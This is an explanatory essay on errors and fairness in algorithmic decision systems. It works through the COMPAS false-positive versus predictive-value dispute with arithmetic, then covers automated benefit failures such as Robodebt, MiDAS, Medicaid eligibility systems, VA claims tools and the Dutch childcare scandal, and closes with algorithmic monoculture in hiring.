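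The known cases are also unusual in ways that helped to expose them. Lipps had bank records showing she was in another state, and Dillon lived hundreds of miles from the crime. That distance may be why their cases are known. Someone who resembles the thief, lives three streets from the bank and was home alone that afternoon would have much more trouble proving the mistake.

Measuring the error rate would require a random sample of searches, with a record of what the police did next and strong independent evidence of who committed each crime. The ACLU alleged that the Pinellas sheriff conducts no internal audits of accuracy. Until an agency collects this data, the cases show how a false match can lead to an arrest, but not how often that happens.

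### Two ways to count the mistakes of COMPAS

Errors in criminal risk scores are harder to see than mistaken identifications, because the scores predict what a known defendant will do. A misidentified person might be able to prove the mistake with bank records, but a defendant can't prove that they wouldn't have committed a crime. Researchers therefore compare the scores of many defendants with what those defendants went on to do. The best-known dispute about such a comparison concerns COMPAS, a score sold by the company Northpointe.

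*Machine Bias* (2016), a ProPublica investigation by Angwin and colleagues, examined risk scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who weren't arrested again within two years, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of White defendants had been rated medium or high risk. Among those who were arrested again, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of White defendants had been rated low risk.

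Northpointe's Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan replied in 2016 that the score was equally accurate for Black and White defendants, because those with the same rating were about equally likely to be arrested again, whatever their race. In ProPublica's data, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of White defendants with medium or high ratings were arrested again.

Both sides' figures were correct. ProPublica compared false positive rates (FPR), the share of non-reoffenders whom the score flags. Northpointe compared positive predictive values (PPV), the share of flagged people who do reoffend. In *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed how the two measures are linked.

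Let p be the base rate of reoffending and FNR the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom the score misses. Among all defendants, the share whom the score correctly flags is p × (1 − FNR). For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so multiplying by this gives the share of all defendants whom the score wrongly flags. Dividing by 1 − p, the share who don't reoffend, gives

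FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a score has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 in two groups of 1,000 people.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 350 |
| Correctly flagged | 325 | 228 |
| Wrongly flagged | 217 | 152 |
| Don't reoffend | 500 | 650 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 23% |

The score is equally reliable for both groups in Northpointe's sense, but a person who won't reoffend is almost twice as likely to be flagged if they belong to the group with the higher base rate. If the base rates differ, no score can have the same positive predictive value, false negative rate and false positive rate in both groups unless it produces no false positives or flags no one who will reoffend. This result is arithmetic, so it applies as much to a judge's hunches as to software.

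A court could lower the first group's false positive rate to 23%, but only if the PPV or the FNR changed. If the PPV stayed at 0.6, the score would have to miss 65% of that group's reoffenders instead of 35%. If the FNR stayed at 0.35, the PPV would have to rise to 0.74, and a score accurate enough to achieve that might not exist. A flag would also then be stronger evidence against a member of that group than against a member of the other.

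Different base rates account for most of the gap between COMPAS's false positive rates, which were 45% for Black defendants and 23% for White defendants. In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants were arrested again. Putting the higher base rate into the formula with the other White figures unchanged raises the false positive rate from 23% to 38%. The rest of the gap arises mainly because COMPAS flagged a larger share of rearrested Black defendants than of rearrested White defendants.

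Those base rates are calculated from arrests, not crimes. Arrest is a proxy for reoffending, and it depends partly on where the police look, which a score or a patrol plan can affect. If police are more likely to arrest a Black person than a White person for the same behavior, the data exaggerate the difference in base rates, and a score can appear equally reliable for both groups while overstating the risk for one of them. Applying the theorem doesn't reveal this error, because every term in it is calculated from the same records.

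Which rate matters more depends partly on who is asking. A judge who sees a flag wants to know how often flags are right, while a defendant who isn't going to reoffend cares about the chance of being flagged. Narayanan (2026), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that the dispute took attention away from the larger question of whether using COMPAS would have been just even if it had made equal errors for both groups. Someone might still object to jailing people for crimes they haven't committed, or to scores that defendants can't understand or challenge. Narayanan and his coauthors on the fairness textbook regard unequal error rates as a meaningful warning sign, but they don't think a designer who equalizes them can stop worrying about fairness.

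That argument is persuasive, but false positives still matter to someone who thinks detention based on risk is sometimes justified, because the number of people a court detains unnecessarily depends on them. Narayanan argues that making this number equal across groups doesn't make it acceptable.

### One score in many courts

The theorem applies to courts as well as to racial groups, because reoffending rates differ from place to place. A vendor may sell one score to many courts. If a flag is equally reliable in all of them, and defendants who don't reoffend are equally likely to be flagged in each, the score must miss a larger share of reoffenders in some courts than in others. The table below assumes that the score misses 35% of reoffenders in every court.

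| Base rate in the court | False positive rate if 60% of flags are right | Share of flags that are right if the false positive rate is 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 43% | 74% |
| 35% | 23% | 60% |
| 10% | 5% | 24% |
| 5% | 2% | 13% |

The right-hand column is closer to what happens when a court adopts a score without adjusting it. The figures in the middle column are possible only if the score separates reoffenders from other people much better in the last court than in the first, and moving the threshold can't achieve that.

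In a court with 10,000 defendants, half of whom reoffend, the score in the right-hand column correctly flags 3,250 people and wrongly flags about 1,170. If only 5% reoffend, it correctly flags 325 and wrongly flags about 2,220, nearly seven for each reoffender it catches. If a state adds courts where few defendants reoffend, wrongful flags grow faster than the number of reoffenders the system identifies, and a national average would not show this difference between courts.

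Evaluations of pretrial scores generally find modest accuracy. In 2018, DeMichele and colleagues tested the Public Safety Assessment on about 165,000 cases in Kentucky. The AUROC, which is 0.5 for random guessing, was about 0.65 for missed court dates, new arrests and new arrests for violent crimes. Studies elsewhere have often found values between 0.6 and 0.7. The studies only cover defendants whom judges released, so they can't directly show what detained defendants would have done.

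A score this accurate may be useful for deciding who gets a reminder about a court date, but it is a weak basis for detention when the outcome it predicts is rare. Suppose 2% of released defendants are arrested for a violent crime, and a score flags a quarter of them along with 10% of everyone else. Out of 10,000 defendants, it flags 50 who would be arrested for a violent crime if released and 980 who wouldn't, so about one flag in 20 is correct. How many of the 980 go to jail depends on how often judges follow the score.

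## What happened when governments automated benefit decisions?

A benefits agency can check everyone it pays, whereas a criminal risk score covers only people the police have already arrested. The biggest failures on record came from software that followed written rules rather than using machine learning. Australia and Michigan used such software, and the US states whose health insurance systems have turned away disabled people apparently do too. The US Department of Veterans Affairs uses machine learning to help gather evidence. The Dutch tax office and the city of Amsterdam went further and used it to choose whom to investigate.

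### Robodebt (rule-based)

From about July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government ran an automated scheme, later nicknamed Robodebt, to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the software took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. If the figures differed, the person had to explain why. The scheme treated anyone who didn't give enough information as owing a debt.

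Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims a benefit of A$700 a fortnight for the other half. The benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200. The person earns nothing while claiming, so is entitled to the full A$700. But the software uses the yearly average of A$1,000 a fortnight, and at that income the benefit would be A$300. It therefore calculates an overpayment of A$400 in each of 13 fortnights and issues a demand for A$5,200.

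Averaging works for someone who earns the same amount all year. Peter Whiteford, who studied the method for the royal commission on the scheme, points out in The Conversation that many people on benefits don't. Students are one example, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. The rule was least reliable for the people who most often need benefits, those who move in and out of work.

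Before the scheme, staff sometimes used averaging, but they pursued only about 20,000 discrepancies a year and could ask an employer for pay records. By late 2016 the scheme was sending about 20,000 letters a week, and claimants had to find the payslips themselves, sometimes from jobs they had left years earlier. The government unlawfully claimed debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,100 each. It collected about A$751 million, partly by taking money from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts.

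Robodebt's flaw was discovered early. The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, but it continued for almost three more years. A tribunal had rejected income averaging in numerous cases, and the government had legal advice that the method was unlawful. Each ruling helped the person who had appealed but left the method in place for everyone else. A large system may collect complaints quickly, but they limit the harm only if the operator acts on them.

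In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quoted the commission's finding that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The government had already canceled the debts and paid about A$112 million in a first settlement. New evidence from the commission led to a second settlement, which the court approved in June 2026. It provides another A$475 million in compensation, plus up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, over three times what the scheme collected.

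AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that about 125,000 people are due to share the new compensation. Fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. People who want an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028. The judge noted many documented deaths connected to these debts, and the settlement covers people who developed a psychiatric illness because of such a death.

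### MiDAS (rule-based)

Michigan's system for unemployment benefits made a similar mistake and also accused claimants of fraud. In October 2013 the state replaced an old mainframe and 400 employees with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) (*Dynamics of Social Harms in an Algorithmic Context*, Malik, Viljanen and colleagues, 2022). The software looked for mismatches between claims and employers' records, and in some cases it spread a quarter's earnings evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt did. It then sent claimants questionnaires, many of them to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they found work. The system could treat a failure to reply as grounds for finding fraud.

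MiDAS produced about twice as many fraud findings as the process it replaced. Malik and colleagues cite an estimate that 85% were false. The state agency's review, finished in 2017, found the same rate among 40,195 findings the software made alone. Employees played some part in another 22,589, and 44% of those were wrong. In total, roughly 44,000 accusations were false. The lower rate doesn't show how many errors the employees prevented, because they may have handled different kinds of cases.

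The state could demand the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount. It seized tax refunds and part of people's wages, and some of the accused lost their homes or went bankrupt. A fraud finding could also make it harder to get housing, credit or a job. Landlords and banks that didn't use MiDAS could still act on its errors by relying on the records it left.

The number of cases overwhelmed the officials who heard appeals, so people waited longer for a decision. The confusing procedure also discouraged many from appealing. Michigan eventually restored human review of fraud cases. Claimants sued in 2015, and the state agreed to settle for $20 million in 2022.

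### Medicaid eligibility (apparently rule-based)

Medicaid, the US public health insurance program for people with low incomes or disabilities, covers about 67 million people. State computer systems help decide who qualifies. At least 25 states have hired the consulting firm Deloitte to build or run theirs, according to *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan’s Disabled*, a July 2026 KFF Health News investigation.

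Marie Noon, a former bank manager in Michigan with a rare inflammatory disease, applied in August 2025. She qualified through a program for disabled adults who work, which counts only half of some people's earnings. The state refused her in September, saying she wasn't disabled and earned too much. The state already had the information about her disability, but her lawyer thinks the system failed to register it and so applied the wrong income formula. State employees Noon called for help hadn't heard of the program. She paid for her medicines herself until the state approved her in January.

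Other disabled people in Michigan ended up in a plan that covers only family planning and sexual health. Something similar happened in Texas to Lilly Livingston, who has Down syndrome and was recovering from major surgery. Texas officials confirm that they enrolled her in the wrong program. Her lawyer says her Medicaid coverage lapsed, which the officials deny.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that the software learns from data. An earlier KFF Health News investigation describes state officials and Deloitte translating policy choices into computer code. The cases therefore belong in the same category as Robodebt and MiDAS, which did not learn from data either.

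Deloitte told KFF Health News that it had found "no system anomalies causing routine denials" for people with disabilities, and pointed out that states own the systems and set their specifications. Michigan says it isn't aware of any widespread problem. In January 2025 it changed the software to check every other kind of coverage before assigning anyone to the family-planning plan, but it says this wasn't to correct an error. In 2024, in a case about Tennessee's Deloitte-built system, a federal judge ruled that the state had violated federal law and the Constitution.

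The advocacy group Upturn (2024) lists faults that recur in several states with Deloitte systems, such as failing to recognize documents submitted online. Shared code might explain the pattern, but so might the program's complicated rules, which any contractor would have to handle. Nobody has published an error rate. Noon's lawyer says her organization gets two or three calls a month about denials like Noon's, but that counts only people who found a lawyer. The contractor may not know the total either. According to KFF Health News, a Deloitte witness testified in a Florida trial that data needed to decide on coverage after childbirth had not been loading. Deloitte fixed the fault, but the witness didn't know how many cases it had affected. Fixing the software helps future applicants, but someone still has to find the people who have already been refused.

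States are now reprogramming these systems to enforce a 2025 federal law that restricts eligibility. Many of the restrictions exempt disabled people, but the exemption works only if the software has correct records of who is disabled. A wrong disability entry that now leads to the wrong income formula could soon also subject someone to more requirements.

### Veterans' claims (one rule-based system, one partly learned)

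Since 2020, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has automated some benefits for the families of dead veterans, from application to payment. The rule-based system can approve a claim but not refuse one, and any claim that doesn't meet its rules goes to an employee.

The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) examined about 8,100 approvals from one year. At least 8,000 of the decisions or letters had a legal or procedural defect, such as an incomplete summary of the evidence. Most of the approvals were still justified, but the inspectors estimated that at least 2% led to improper payments, totaling at least $2.7 million. They told VA about the problems in March 2025 and found similar ones in a sample from that fall, because a faulty rule repeats its error until someone rewrites it. VA accepted the recommendations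 at least in part but criticized the sampling method. Wrong decisions by this system generally lead the government to pay money it doesn't owe, whereas a wrong refusal would leave a bereaved family to prove its case.

VA uses a different tool, Automated Decision Support (ADS), for veterans' own disability claims. ADS searches a veteran's file and federal records and prepares a summary for the employee who decides the claim. The War Horse reports that ADS covers more than 170 diagnostic codes and is part of a $485 million contract with IBM. GovExec's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* (2026) reports that VA's inventory lists ADS as using machine learning to retrieve information. ADS is therefore partly a learned system, but it uses machine learning to help find evidence, not to predict whether a veteran deserves the benefit.

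*As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar* (Hogan, 2026) reported in November that VA employees say the tool, ADS, makes mistakes that can delay benefits or lead to denials. Jason Anderson, a former claims rater, told The War Horse that it was "really hit or miss" and that he often had to find what it had overlooked. VA says that ADS makes no decisions and can't deny a claim, and that it has improved the tool since inspectors found faults in 2023. But if the tool's summary leaves out one important page from a file of 2,000, an employee who relies on it may still deny the claim for lack of evidence.

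VA also says that accuracy is rising. By its count, employees now decide about 94% of individual medical issues correctly, up from a low of 90% in late 2024 but below the roughly 97% of spring 2022. Only about 83% of whole claims are free of errors, because a claim usually contains several issues. If a claim has three issues, each independently right 94% of the time, the chance that all three are right is 0.94³, or about 83%. The inspector general's office finds more errors than VA does, partly because VA uses a shorter checklist.

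Errors could have causes other than the tool. NOTUS's *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes* (2026) describes production quotas, mandatory overtime and the loss of 2,400 claims processors. VA denied 35% of claims in fiscal 2024 and 39% in the last three months of 2025. Unlike the contractors in Medicare's WISeR pilot, VA employees don't earn a share of what a denial saves, but they can still benefit from a quick denial if it helps them meet a quota. The tool and the quotas can also contribute to the same error, since an employee under a quota has less time to look for what a summary left out. Measuring the effect of ADS would require comparing similar claims decided with and without it under the same quotas, and VA's general accuracy rates don't provide that comparison.

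NOTUS also reports that about 9,600 of more than 10,000 appeals to the federal veterans' court in fiscal 2025 involved errors. As with the appeals against UnitedHealth, these figures don't give an error rate for all claims.

The average time to decide a veteran's claim fell from 141 days in January 2025 to 81 days by April 2026, which matters a great deal to someone who can't work. But the number of pending requests for a second review has doubled since the start of 2025, and a veteran who is wrongly denied in 81 days may wait much longer for the money. VA may soon automate more of the process. Thomas (2026) told Congress in *VA Disability Benefits* that VA expects generative AI to help with preliminary decisions, and warned that errors could be harder to detect because such systems are opaque.

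### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal (learned)

The Dutch tax office pays parents a childcare allowance in advance and can reclaim it later. From 2013 it used a learned system, the risk classification model, to score applications by how likely they were to contain an error. Officials examined the highest-scoring applications, but Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that they were not told why a score was high. One of the inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and the Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that this use was unlawful and discriminatory.

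The model influenced whom officials examined, but the amount they demanded depended on the tax office's reading of the law. Under that reading, a parent who couldn't prove they had paid their full personal contribution could lose the entire year's allowance. Suppose a family received €9,000 and should have contributed €1,000 but could document only €900. Under a proportionate rule, the family would repay about €900, but the tax office could demand all €9,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019.

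Officials did further damage through decisions that did not involve the model. When they suspected a childcare agency of fraud, they sometimes stopped payments to all its clients. They classified some parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence and refused them normal repayment plans. The tax office also deducted childcare debts from other allowances, so a missing receipt from a childminder could reduce a family's help with rent.

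A family's expected loss was roughly the chance of an examination, times the chance that officials found something wrong, times the amount they reclaimed. Using nationality in the model raised the chance of an examination for foreign parents. The all-or-nothing rule raised the amount reclaimed for everyone, tenfold in the example. If the office had chosen the same number of applications at random, it would still have ruined families, though probably a smaller share of them would have been foreign nationals. A legal right to human review wouldn't have been enough either, because officials were already reviewing the flagged applications and applying the all-or-nothing rule.

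The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Early estimates put the number of wronged parents at about 26,000, but almost 70,000 people applied for compensation, and by 2025 the state had recognized about 40,000 of them as victims. They receive at least €30,000 each, and those with larger losses can claim more. In 2025 the government planned for settlements to continue into 2027, eight years after the court changed its reading of the law.

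### Amsterdam's Smart Check (learned)

Amsterdam designed a machine-learning system, Smart Check, with this history in mind. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* described the project in a joint 2025 investigation. The software was meant to flag welfare applications that needed a closer look, as caseworkers already did. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and to choose them more fairly.

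Its developers fitted the model to about 3,400 past investigations. They used 15 characteristics, such as a person's assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out nationality, gender and age. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that mostly adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic, so that staff can see what raised a score. A flag led only to an investigation, and a person investigated and made the decision.

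The first version left out nationality, but in tests it still wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others, so the developers reweighted the training data. In its standard form, this method weights each case by the number of cases with the same group and outcome that there would be if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by the actual number. Suppose past investigations found a problem in 300 of 500 migrants' cases and 200 of 500 other people's. If group and outcome were unrelated, each group would have 250 cases with a problem. Each migrant's case with a problem therefore gets a weight of 250/300, or 0.83, and each of the others' gets 250/200, or 1.25. Among cases without a problem, migrants' get 1.25 and others' get 0.83. The model then learns from weighted data in which half of each group had a problem.

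Reweighting greatly reduced the measured bias, and in 2023 the city tried Smart Check on about 1,600 new applications. The model was now biased in a different direction, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did but was no better at finding applications with real problems.

Some of the new bias may have been chance. If the pilot included 400 blameless applicants from each of two groups, a model that treated both groups alike would still produce a gap as large as 20% versus 25% wrongly flagged about one time in eleven. But the city had promised a system that was fairer and more accurate than its staff, and the pilot showed neither improvement. A council representing welfare recipients had opposed the project from early on, partly for treating applicants as suspects. Amsterdam ended the project in November 2023.

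The pilot did Amsterdam's applicants little harm because the city had compared the model with its caseworkers before relying on it. Australia and Michigan made that comparison only after they had sent out the demands. Ending Smart Check didn't remove bias from Amsterdam's welfare checks, because the model was trained on investigations that city staff had chosen and carried out, and the same staff went back to screening applications without it.

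## What happens when many employers screen applicants with the same algorithm?

When a government wrongly refuses someone a benefit, that person usually has no other agency to try. A job applicant can apply to another employer, but this protects them less in an algorithmic monoculture, where many decision-makers use the same or similar algorithms.

Employers buy much of their screening software from a few vendors. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that over 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants, and that by May 2023 more than 60 of the Fortune 100 companies used the same vendor, HireVue. A shared algorithm can leave employers with worse staff, although critics worry mostly about its effects on applicants.

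### A better ranking and worse hires

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can have its own staff rank the candidates or buy a ranking from a vendor. The vendor's ranking is more accurate, but if both firms buy it, they get the same ranking. The firms hire in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available.

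Suppose there are three candidates, and one of them is far better than the other two.

| Where a ranking puts the best candidate | Firm's own staff | Vendor's algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 70% |
| Second | 20% | 15% |
| Last | 20% | 15% |

If both firms rely on their own staff, the firm that hires first gets the best candidate 60% of the time. When it doesn't, the second firm has to choose between the best candidate and one other person. Its staff choose the best candidate 70% of the time, which is the 60% of cases where they rank that candidate first plus half of the 20% where they rank that candidate second. The chance that one of the firms hires the best candidate is 60% + 40% × 70% = 88%. If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two people on the same list. The chance is then 85%, because the algorithm ranks the best candidate first 70% of the time and second 15%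 of the time.

Each firm nevertheless has a reason to buy the algorithm, whatever the other firm does:

| Chance that this firm hires the best candidate | Other firm uses its staff | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its staff | 44% | 40.5% |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

Both firms therefore buy the algorithm, and each has a 42.5% chance of hiring the best candidate, instead of the 44% it would have if both relied on staff. The loss comes from the second hire. When the algorithm fails to rank the best candidate first, it ranks that person second only half the time, while staff reassessing the remaining candidates would pick the best one 70% of the time. The firms' combined chance would be highest, at 91%, if only one used the algorithm, but the other would then gain by buying it too.

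Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that two firms can both choose an algorithm that is more accurate than their staff and both end up worse off. For any level of staff accuracy, such an algorithm exists if two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice on either list is on average better than the second choice on the same list. Second, the firm that hires second does better if the firm ahead of it used a less accurate ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare the result to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everybody's journey slower. The first condition also implies that a committee with two posts to fill should hire its first choice and then rank the remaining candidates from scratch, rather than hire the second choice on its original list.

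The conditions don't always hold. In one standard model of ranking errors, it makes no difference whether firms share a ranking, and in another, with 15 candidates, the second firm does better by copying the first. The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are also small. Total quality falls by about 4% in an example with three candidates, and each firm's average result falls from 0.552 to 0.551 in one with three firms. A much better algorithm would help both firms. In the example above, putting the best candidate in its top two more than 88% of the time would be enough. Still, the result shows that a vendor can't establish that its product improves hiring across a market just by testing it at one firm. Correlated errors can make the average result worse here, although they left the average number of errors unchanged in the earlier variance calculation.

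### One vendor and 156 employers

Bommasani and colleagues studied employers that all used one vendor, pymetrics, which screens applicants with online games. They obtained pymetrics records from December 2018 to December 2022 covering 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

Applicants play 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed and trust. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to tell at least 50 of the employer's current staff in that role apart from random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.5 means "do not recommend". On average, the models scored 41.8% of applications below 0.5. Bommasani and colleagues count these as rejections because a position drew about 2,400 applications on average and no recruiter could read them all, but they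 don't know what each employer did with the recommendations.

Systemic rejection occurs when every decision-maker a person applies to rejects that person. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, and of those who applied to ten, 4% got none. If every model had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the figures would have been roughly 3% and 0.02%. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% is about 21 people, but systemic rejection was more common than expected by chance at every number of applications.

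Several features of the system link its decisions. Employers shared 42 of the models, and anyone who applied to two employers with the same model was certain to get the same score from both, but few people did. More often, decisions were linked because pymetrics let people play the games only once every 330 days and reused the results. If an applicant played badly, those results counted in every application they made to a pymetrics client during that time.

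People who apply ten times are also unusual, since those who find a job tend to stop applying. To avoid relying on them, Bommasani and colleagues picked 1,000 applicants at random and had pymetrics score them with 495 models. Scoring worked for 939 of them, and each got recommendations from at least 52 models. Since nobody applies everywhere, the researchers then limited each person to a plausible set of models, 145 on average, that had each scored at least one applicant also scored by a model the person had really faced. Applicants who picked at random from their set had to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions had been independent. These figures cover only screening, after which a recruiter still has to consider the application.

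### Shared mistakes or real differences?

Rejections can also cluster without shared software, because some applicants are weaker than others. Suppose a fifth of applicants suit few jobs, and each employer, judging independently, rejects these people 85% of the time and everyone else 31% of the time. The overall rejection rate is then 41.8%, as at pymetrics. In this example, 11% of people who apply to four positions are rejected for all four, and 4% of those who apply to ten are rejected for all ten, which are almost exactly the figures in the study.

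For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues analyzed an earlier experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large US companies. They treated résumés with the same name and other key details as one applicant, and found about as many systemic rejections as independent decisions would produce. But the experiment's designers had made the résumés about equally appealing, so employers had few real differences in quality to agree about. The result therefore doesn't show that employers would judge real applicants independently.

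The study therefore shows that pymetrics tended to reject the same people repeatedly, but not that those rejections were mistaken. It did not measure how well applicants would have done the jobs, or whether the scores predict performance. There is some reason to doubt that they do, since the models give higher scores to people who play games the way current employees do, which is a proxy for being good at the job. If the proxy is poor, a capable person may face the same mistake many times. The findings also come from one vendor with an unusual method, and software that reads résumés may behave differently.

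### Disparities that disappear in the total

A second finding doesn't depend on how good the applicants were. US regulators use a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule to spot possible discrimination. It divides the share of a group's applicants that an employer selects by the share selected from the most successful group. If the ratio is below 0.8 and the difference is statistically significant, the hiring practice has an adverse impact and may deserve investigation.

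Taken together, the pymetrics models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. An earlier analysis by pymetrics researchers had also pooled the data and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny. But the US guidelines apply to each job separately. When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position, they found an adverse impact on Black applicants in 82 of the 772 positions with enough data (10.6%), which received about 26% of Black applicants' applications. They found an adverse impact on Asian applicants in 47 of 883 positions, which received 15% of Asian applicants' applications. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants to these positions at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have passed.

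Combining results across positions can hide a disparity in one of them. Suppose one position's model recommends 60% of White applicants and 42% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.7, while another's recommends 50% of White applicants and 60% of Black applicants. If each position gets the same number of applicants from each group, the combined rates are 55% and 51%. That ratio of 0.93 looks fine, even though Black applicants for the first position are still at a disadvantage.

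The company had tried to remove bias from each model, and the games don't ask about race. The true number of affected positions may be higher, because 60% of applicants didn't state their race and the researchers left out positions where too few did. But an adverse impact doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. The legality depends partly on whether another method would have served the business as well with less effect on the group, and the researchers couldn't determine this.

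### The same number of people without jobs

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), the philosopher Brian Hedden and the computer scientist Manish Raghavan, who also co-wrote the 2021 result, argue that critics have exaggerated the danger of exclusion. They point out that if the numbers of jobs and candidates are fixed, the same number of people go without work whether or not firms share an algorithm. A candidate rejected by one firm may still be hired by another, because the first firm's favorite is no longer available and the runner-up may be the next firm's top choice.

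In their example, Firm 1 and then Firm 2 each hire one of three candidates, A, B and C. If nothing is known about the algorithms, every ranking is equally likely. A shared algorithm can rank the three in six ways, and C is not hired in the two where C comes last, so C's risk is one third. With separate algorithms there are 36 possible pairs of rankings. C is not hired if Firm 1 ranks A first and Firm 2 ranks B above C, or if Firm 1 ranks B first and Firm 2 ranks A above C. Each case covers six pairs, so C's risk is 12 out of 36, which is also one third.

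Critics also fear that a shared algorithm could shut out a whole racial or other social group. Hedden and Raghavan reply that this depends on how biased the algorithms are. If each one ranks some group at the very bottom, a shared algorithm is sure to exclude a group, while separate ones might not. If none is that biased, a shared algorithm can't exclude a whole group, but separate ones still could through an unlucky combination of choices. They add that discrimination is easier to find and fix when one ranking determines the outcomes. The pymetrics study supports this, because its researchers could follow the same people from employer to employer only because one vendor held all the records.

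An applicant who sends 25 applications instead of 10 improves their own chances, but if everyone does so, the number of jobs stays the same. Systemic rejection by pymetrics therefore doesn't show that the software raised unemployment, since other applicants presumably got the jobs.

The same amount of unemployment can do more harm if it always falls on the same people. Suppose the two firms hire afresh every year for ten years. If they share a ranking that never changes, C is out of work for all ten years. If the ranking is redrawn at random each year, each candidate is out of work for three years and four months on average. The total is ten years in both cases, but long unemployment tends to drain savings, damage health and put off later employers, so C's ten years probably do more damage than ten years shared among three people.

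Hedden and Raghavan doubt that separate algorithms would spread unemployment more evenly than a shared one. A decent algorithm takes account of new qualifications and recent work, so its ranking will change. Separate algorithms can also leave the same person unemployed repeatedly. If Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C, Firm 2 ranks them C, B, A, and each hires its top candidate, then A and C get the jobs. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, A and C still get the jobs and B is out of work again. This example shows that separate algorithms don't guarantee a more even spread, but it doesn't show how often real rankings change. At pymetrics, an applicant's game results stayed the same for up to 330 days, however much the applicant had learned in the meantime.

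The argument also depends on the number of places being fixed. Hedden and Raghavan think this is roughly true of college admissions and lending as well as hiring, and they leave medicine and criminal justice to later work. The number of false accusations clearly isn't fixed in the benefit systems in Australia and Michigan, where an agency can wrongly accuse any number of people of owing money and accusing one person doesn't spare another.

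### What firms lose when they all know the same thing

Hedden and Raghavan take two other objections more seriously. One is that sharing an algorithm loses information. Firms that assess candidates separately may each notice something the others miss, so a market with many independent judgments can use more information than a market with one.

In simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms saw each candidate's true value plus a random error. Firms with separate estimates hired better people than firms that shared a single estimate of the same accuracy. But firms did best when they shared an ensemble, an algorithm that combines many others, in this case by averaging all the separate estimates. If 25 firms have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, the error in their average estimate has a standard deviation of only 0.1.

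Separate judgments are less valuable if they share the same errors, and Hedden and Raghavan consider it implausible that employers' judgments would be independent. For example, research has found that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. Hedden and Raghavan also argue that competition limits the damage, because a firm can profit by finding good people whom the shared algorithm screens out. They cite a theorem that when firms choose freely between shared and independent rankings, the total quality of hires can't fall below half of what is possible. This guarantee is weak, but they expect the loss to be much less than half in most cases.

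The other objection, which Hedden and Raghavan find perhaps the most compelling, concerns exploration, which means trying options that look worse but might turn out to be better. Suppose the first few people who moved from teaching into sales happened to do badly. If every firm relies on an algorithm that has learned from those cases, no firm hires another teacher and nobody discovers the mistake. If firms learn separately, some will have had better luck with the first teachers they hired and will keep hiring teachers. Hedden and Raghavan prove a version of this for a choice between two options, where everyone picks whichever has done better so far. Over a long enough period, a society whose members all share their information is more likely than one divided into separate groups to end up wrong about which option is better.

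Hiring forces some exploration, because firms can't all employ the same favorite and most must go further down the list. In a simulation with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, firms with their own information still did better than firms that all relied on a single source. Pooling all the firms' initial information led to the best hires, and society ended up knowing about as much about the candidates as it did when firms kept their information separate. The simulation assumes that every firm learns how well each worker performs, even at other firms, but real firms rarely publish this.

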